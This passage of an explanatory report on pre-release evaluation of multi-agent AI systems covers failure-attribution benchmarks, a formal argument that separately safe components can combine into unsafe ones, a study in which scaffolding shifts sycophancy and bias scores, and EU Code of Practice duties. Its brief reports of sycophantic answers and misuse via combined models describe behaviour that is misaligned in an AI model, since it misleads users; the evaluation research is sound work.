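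None of the three most common failures means that a model lacked the knowledge it needed for a subtask. Cemri and colleagues also report improvements of 9.4% and 15.6% from redesigning systems without changing the models. They found that verifiers often made only superficial checks, so a real checker may catch far fewer than the 80% of errors assumed above.

These percentages measure how often each failure appears in the logs, not how often it causes the wrong answer. An agent may repeat a step and then fail for another reason.

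### Letting a model find the error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the cause of a failure more strictly. It calls an error *decisive* if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would turn the failure into a success. The earliest decisive error in a run counts as the cause. The paper's benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and step in each run. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion, so the reference answers depend partly on judgement.

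With GPT-4o reading the logs, the best methods identified the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5% of cases and the step responsible in only 14.2%. The methods were more useful when their results were combined across logs. On the logs from Magentic-One, the one hand-built system in the set, every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures.

Accuracy has since improved, especially on short logs. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), a model first turns the log into a graph showing which outputs later steps reused. The model then explores the graph as an agent with tools. It starts from a suspicious step and works backwards, opening parts of the original log as needed. It moves the blame to an earlier step only if the original log confirms that the error was already there. The table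 gives the results with Claude Opus 5.

| Logs | Method | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically built systems | Whole log in one prompt | 67.2 | 46.4 |
| Automatically built systems | Graph | 71.2 | 55.2 |
| Hand-built system | Whole log in one prompt | 50.0 | 22.4 |
| Hand-built system | Graph | 63.8 | 29.3 |

Much of the progress seems to come from better models. With the whole log in one prompt, GPT-4o had found the right step in only 13.5% of the runs from automatically built systems. On the same runs, the graph method came within three steps of the error 84% of the time, but those logs have at most ten steps, so a guess near the middle would often be that close. In the hand-built system's logs, which have up to 130 steps, the method found the exact step in 17 of 58 cases.

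*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a simple rule-based method that looks only for error messages, repetition and drift from the task. The method found the right step in 17.2% of the longer logs, the same rate as GPT-4o. GPT-4o was much better on the short logs, finding the right step in 30.2% of them, compared with 12.7% for the rule-based method.

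Larger benchmarks avoid the doubtful labels by creating errors on purpose. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 originally successful runs that failed after one error was inserted into each. The cause is therefore known, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that can reveal the answer. On the AFTraj benchmark, a classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, but did better on inserted errors and worse on natural ones. Evaluators should test such a tool on natural errors before using it on real failures.

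At this accuracy, automatic attribution is best used to sort many failed runs and suggest which part to examine. To confirm a suspected error, the evaluator can correct that step and run the rest again several times. They should also rerun the original step the same number of times, because some failed runs succeed on a second attempt without any correction.

### What a null result means

A null result means one arrangement, with its particular prompts, models and budget, showed no gain on the tasks tested. The claim that the models cannot do the tasks together is much stronger, because it covers every other way of dividing the work and combining the answers. Much can depend on the arrangement. Cemri and colleagues got improvements from the same models by changing it, and the database agent in Yang and Shi's customer-service team carried out orders far more often after a repair.

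Chance can also hide a gain. In the earlier constructed comparison, which had 200 tasks and a margin of error of 6 points, a measured gain of zero would be compatible with a true gain of 5 points.

Substitution tests make a null result more informative. In the invented example above, the combination scored 48%, but supplying a correct division and correct subanswers raised the score to 88%. The original composer is therefore good enough for most of these tasks, and the evaluator should try a better prompt or more attempts for the solver before giving up on the combination. If the solver still fails on well-written subquestions, that is evidence that the models lack something this division needs, though a different division might not need it.

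If the score stays low even with correct subanswers and the strongest available composer, better solvers will not help. Either the division leaves out something necessary, or combining the answers is the hard part. The evaluator can test the first possibility by writing a different division for a few failed tasks. A report of the null result should state which divisions the evaluator tried, the budget, the margin of error and the score after each substitution.

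## What the results mean for testing before release

A company about to release a model wants to know what people will be able to do with it. Many of those people will also have other models, so testing the new model alone answers only part of that question. Evaluators should choose what else to test based on whether they are making a claim about a model, a product or what users can achieve.

### Models and systems

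Singapore AISI's official guidance, *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), describes the model as the core engine and the system as the complete product around it. A system may add document search, filters, tools or several cooperating agents. The same weakness has different effects depending on how the model is used. A model that invents facts might get a historical event wrong, a customer-service chatbot built on it might invent a refund policy, and an agent might pay out the wrong refund.

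Even a single model's score applies only to the harness it was tested in. In late 2024, government institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore ran GSM8K on the same model with the same style of prompt and got different results. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports that the institutes traced the differences to token limits and to how their software extracted the answers.

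The table uses the scores from the earlier constructed comparison to show what different claims need.

| Claim | What to test | What to name |
|---|---|---|
| This model solves 62% of the tasks | The model alone | Harness, budget and scoring rule |
| This product solves 69% | The product as users receive it | Product version and, if possible, every model in it |
| Users can solve at least 69% | Arrangements that users could build | The other models, the tools and the budget |

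The words "at least" in the last row matter because someone may find a better arrangement. A claim that users *cannot* do something is much harder to support, since a null result covers only the arrangements tested.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, a study from ICML 2025, found that testing models one at a time can miss misuse that becomes possible when models are combined.

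### Why separate checks give no guarantee

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a formal argument for testing combinations. Spera represents a system as a set of abilities and a list of rules for what those abilities make possible together. In a travel-booking example, a discounted package becomes available only when the system can book a flight, book a hotel and arrange insurance.

For a set of abilities A, the closure cl(A) contains A and everything the rules can produce from it, applied as often as necessary. If F is the set of forbidden outcomes, A is safe when

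$$\mathrm{cl}(A) \cap F = \varnothing$$

Suppose a forbidden outcome f needs two abilities at once, u₁ and u₂. One component has only u₁ and the other has only u₂. Then

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}$$

Each component passes its own check, but the two together reach f. This could not happen if every rule needed only one ability, because the combination could then reach only what one of the components reaches alone.

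One counterexample is enough to prove that separate checks, however careful, give no guarantee for the whole. Spera acknowledges that the example is deliberately simple and that the underlying mathematics is not new. Security researchers, for instance, have long studied how attackers combine permissions that are harmless on their own.

The proof does not show how likely such an outcome is or how large its effect would be. In Spera's framework, a component either has an ability or lacks it, and every rule works every time, but real combinations are less reliable. The framework also needs a complete list of rules. If the evaluator doesn't know that u₁ and u₂ together produce f, the calculation will wrongly classify the combination as safe.

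Spera also examined 900 recorded tasks from two benchmarks of multi-tool use and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several abilities at once. Such steps therefore seem common when a system uses several tools, but the figure does not measure how often they lead to a forbidden outcome, or how often two separately tested models each have one of the necessary abilities.

Given the rules, a computer can check any one combination quickly. Spera's definitions also allow a fast test of whether a set of abilities is a *minimal* unsafe one, meaning that removing any single ability makes it safe. The test computes the closure of the whole set and then the closure without each ability in turn. Spera's claim that this problem is hard in general therefore seems to be wrong. However, the number of minimal unsafe sets can become unmanageable. If an outcome needs 20 ingredients and either of two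 abilities can supply each one, there are 2²⁰ such sets, more than a million.

### The same models in four configurations

A larger system can also change how safely a model behaves, even if the system adds no other model. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured this in a pre-registered study, for which he published his hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. He gave six models 2,617 test items in each of four configurations:

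- **Direct call:** the model answers the question once.
- **ReAct:** the model can use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad before it answers.
- **Critic:** a second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question, copies of it answer the parts, and a final call combines the answers.

The items came from four benchmarks, which test for social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and whether a model refuses harmful requests while answering harmless ones. Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded responses came from the wrong version of Gemini, so Gemini 3 Pro has no sycophancy results and its averages are not comparable with those of the other models.

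The table shows the percentage of safe or correct answers in direct calls, and the change in percentage points in the other configurations.

| Model | Direct call (%) | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
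| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6 | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| All responses | 75.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

On average, ReAct and the critic changed the score by less than 2 points, which Gringras had decided in advance was too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, which is about one extra unsafe or wrong answer for every 14 questions.

Much of that drop probably came from the software between the calls. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually passed the workers a subquestion without the answer options. Gringras ran 200 of the items again with the options in every worker's prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 189 correctly in direct calls, 157 with ordinary map-reduce, and 186 when the workers had the options. Llama 4 scored 158, 143 and 143 in the same three conditions, so it did not recover at all. The lower scores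 apply to anyone who uses this version of map-reduce, but they do not show that splitting a task makes a model less safe in general.

The averages also hide large changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The critic raised the TruthfulQA score from 83.5% to 87.6% but lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer. A separate experiment may explain this drop: models told to look hard for bias more often answered "cannot be determined", even when the passage settled the question.

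The form of the question also mattered. On a smaller set of items, the models gave non-sycophantic answers 33.7% of the time when choosing from a list and 53.3% when writing their own. A language model graded the written answers and a fixed rule graded the multiple-choice ones, so part of this gap may come from the grading. For BBQ, the gap shrank from 16.2 points in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier account of the study, to 4.8 points in the October 2026 version of the paper.

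Gringras argues that a single overall safety score is a poor basis for release decisions. He estimates the reliability of such a score at 0.251, where 1 would be perfect, but the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the score could be nearly useless or quite good. The same change helped some models and harmed others, which is a more convincing reason to test each configuration.

The study has important limits for anyone evaluating combinations of models. Copies of one model filled every role, so it does not show what a second model adds. The benchmarks test everyday behaviour, not dangerous abilities. Gringras also built most of the software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. Excluding Opus from the results, the drop under map-reduce is 5.6 points.

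### Current requirements and guidance

The EU's Code of Practice gives companies a voluntary way to meet the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models. Regulators will presume that companies following the Code comply with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, but companies have until August 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

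The Code's safety chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to companies that provide the most advanced models and covers models rather than systems. But under its introductory principles, risk assessment should also consider, as far as companies can reasonably foresee, how the whole system is built, any "other software into which the model may be integrated", and how much computing power the model will have when it runs. An orchestrator is such software, so a foreseeable combination of models seems to fall within the principle. A short capability elicitation test of the bare model is therefore not enough if customers will run it in a larger system with ample computing power.

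The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. A company that trains a small orchestrator to direct other companies' models may therefore not have these duties, even if its product outperforms every model it calls.

GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* proposes checking, among other things, whether a company has documented the system prompts of all its own AI systems that use the model. This documentation helps an evaluator reproduce those systems, but not the ones that other companies build. The Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) partly addresses this gap, because companies that sign it commit to giving relevant information to anyone who plans to build the model into a system.

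Company commitments also mention systems. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which the risks from "a model or system" would be intolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reviewed early safety frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and found that they mainly covered model capabilities. The paper recommends that evaluators also examine "capability interactions, and model interactions".

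Even so, Raman and colleagues focus on models rather than systems, because one large model usually plays the central role in an AI product. This is a reasonable starting point for a chatbot, but it fits less well when several strong models share the work. In Fugu Ultra, for example, the most important model can change from one question to the next.

Methods for testing groups of agents are still developing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists adversarial testing of several agents together as a research priority and recommends monitoring groups of agents after release. It had more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities.

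### Too many combinations

One objection to testing combinations is that there are far too many. Forty models form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and a new release adds another 40 pairs and 780 groups of three. Each group can also divide the roles in several ways, with different prompts, tools and budgets.

An evaluator could never finish testing everything, partly because results can go out of date quickly, as Fugu Ultra's did when Sakana AI added newer models to its pool about a month after release.

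The objection rules out exhaustive testing, but testing a few well-chosen combinations can still show that a single-model score is too low. Finding no gain is less informative. Gringras's results show that the same arrangement can have opposite effects on two models, so an evaluator should not assume that a result with one partner holds for another.

### Choosing partner models

For testing, a few strong partners are a better choice than the largest possible pool, because real models can do worse with more partners. GPT-5 did better when it directed the Conductor's three strongest workers than when it directed all seven. In Spera's framework, by contrast, every part of a safe set is also safe, so a single check of the largest combination would cover all smaller ones.

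It is reasonable to test a new model with at least two partner models. One should be the strongest model that likely users can buy access to. The other should be the strongest openly released model, because users can modify it and run it without the developer's oversight. Bengio and colleagues report estimates that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, so the open partner may be almost as capable as the first.

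The evaluator should also test the new model in different roles. Two models can fill the roles of decomposer, solver and composer in eight ways, six of which use both models. Pairing the new model with each of two partners therefore gives 12 arrangements. The evaluator can try all 12 on a small set of tasks, then run the best two or three on new tasks with the full set of controls. The new tasks matter because the arrangements that score best in a small pilot may have done so partly by luck.

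Testers can supply correct subtask answers, as in the tests for locating faults, to measure what a combination would achieve with a given division and a perfect solver, even if no such solver exists yet. Suppose the division is sound in 90% of tasks and the composer succeeds in 95% of those. If we ignore lucky recoveries from earlier errors, the combination would succeed in 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of tasks. If the composer succeeded in only 60% of those soundly divided tasks, the limit would be 54%, and raising it would take a better division or composer.

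This test requires tasks for which someone can write the correct subanswers. That may be difficult for research problems, which could be where combining models matters most.

### When to test again

Companies that follow the EU Code carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and again under certain conditions. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at trigger points they choose. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code lists examples of these triggers, including elapsed time, training compute, stages of development, changes in user access, the computing power available when the model is used, and new "affordances" such as access to a tool.

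Most of these examples concern changes to the company's own model or how it is used. For combinations of models, the evaluator should add outside events, such as the release of a much stronger partner model or of an orchestrator that users can easily adopt. A large price cut can also matter, because users can then make more calls for the same money.

A trigger works best if it is linked to a result that would change the decision. Suppose the company would add safeguards if a combination solved 60% of a set of tasks. As before, the division is sound in 90% of tasks and the composer succeeds in 95% of those with correct answers. The current solver gets all the necessary subtasks right in 60% of tasks, so the combination scores about 51%. To reach the threshold, a solver would have to manage

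$$\frac{0.60}{0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 0.70$$

The evaluator can therefore keep the subtasks from the first test and run each major new model on them. If a model gets all the necessary subtasks right in, say, 65% of tasks, the evaluator should repeat the full test. This approach takes much less work than testing every combination after every release.

The stored subtasks test only the solver, though. A new model might divide the task better or combine the answers more reliably, and the screen would miss either improvement. Evaluators still need to run full tests at regular intervals, with new divisions of the task.

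### Safety margins and the finished product

Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds with "adequate margins of safety" to allow for uncertainty. For a combination, the margin has to cover both chance variation in the score and untried arrangements of the models. In the constructed comparison, the combination scored 69% on 200 tasks. This is just below a threshold of 70%, but the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 75%, so a company that wants reasonable confidence that the true score is below the threshold should not treat the result as a pass.

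Allowing for untested arrangements is harder because gains vary so much. With full budgets, the Conductor outscored its best worker by about 4 points, while DisCIPL, with the help of its program, beat GPT-4o alone by 57 points on sentence tasks. A 10-point margin would have covered the first gain but fallen 47 points short of the second. A margin large enough to cover both would also lead companies to restrict many models that pose little risk. Margins are therefore most useful alongside tests of actual combinations on similar tasks.

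If a product uses a fixed set of models, evaluators can avoid much of the problem by testing the product itself. Singapore AISI recommends giving testers the same access as real users and reproducing the product's tools, memory and filters, but keeping the test isolated from live services. Evaluators should also record what reaches each model, since a missing answer option or a lost instruction can change the result. If the product fails, they can test its parts separately to find out, for example, whether private data leaks through a tool or in the final answer.

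A test of the finished product is the best evidence about that product, but Singapore AISI notes that such results are hard to compare across deployments because each test depends so much on its context. The test also leaves out anything users add. Someone can give the product's answer to another model, so a company that sells access to its model still needs some tests with outside partners.

### Responsibility across companies

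When one company sells a combination of models, that company should have the main duty to test the combination. Sakana AI, for example, decides which models its Fugu system can call and trains the orchestrator that directs them. Each model's developer sees at most the calls to its own model and cannot test a workflow it does not know about. Developers can still help by documenting their models and warning customers about changes to them.

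Bengio and colleagues point out that responsibility for AI agents is spread across developers, companies that deploy them, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and that none of them can ensure safety alone. But each company can use this as an excuse to leave the testing to the others. Giving the main duty to test to whoever chooses the combination of models avoids this problem when a company makes that choice. However, a small firm can assemble a powerful system from other companies' models without having the staff or money to test it well. The developers of the largest models may then have to provide test tools or share the cost.

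When users combine models themselves, no company is in charge of the combined system. Each developer should test its model with a few representative partners before release and again when a trigger occurs. Holding a developer responsible for every model that others might release later would be unreasonable. Developers of open models should be especially thorough before release, because they cannot recall downloaded copies.

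It also becomes harder for one company to decide alone whether to restrict access to a model. If a combination of other models can match the restricted one, as Sakana AI claims for Fugu, withholding that model from the public does less to limit what people can do. Rival companies may be reluctant to share the results that would show whether a combination can match it. The Code encourages them to share evaluation methods and equipment, and to make agreements for exchanging information about risks. National institutes could also run the tests, since they do not sell any of the models. The GSM8K exercise suggests that the institutes would first need to agree on a harness.

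If something goes wrong, records matter as much as tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the Code must give other developers, users and third parties a clear way to report serious incidents. The companies' own reports to the authorities are due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and must describe the chain of events and the model's involvement. A developer whose model supplied one subanswer usually won't know the rest of that chain. The company that runs the combination should therefore log which model received each prompt, what it returned and which later step used the answer.
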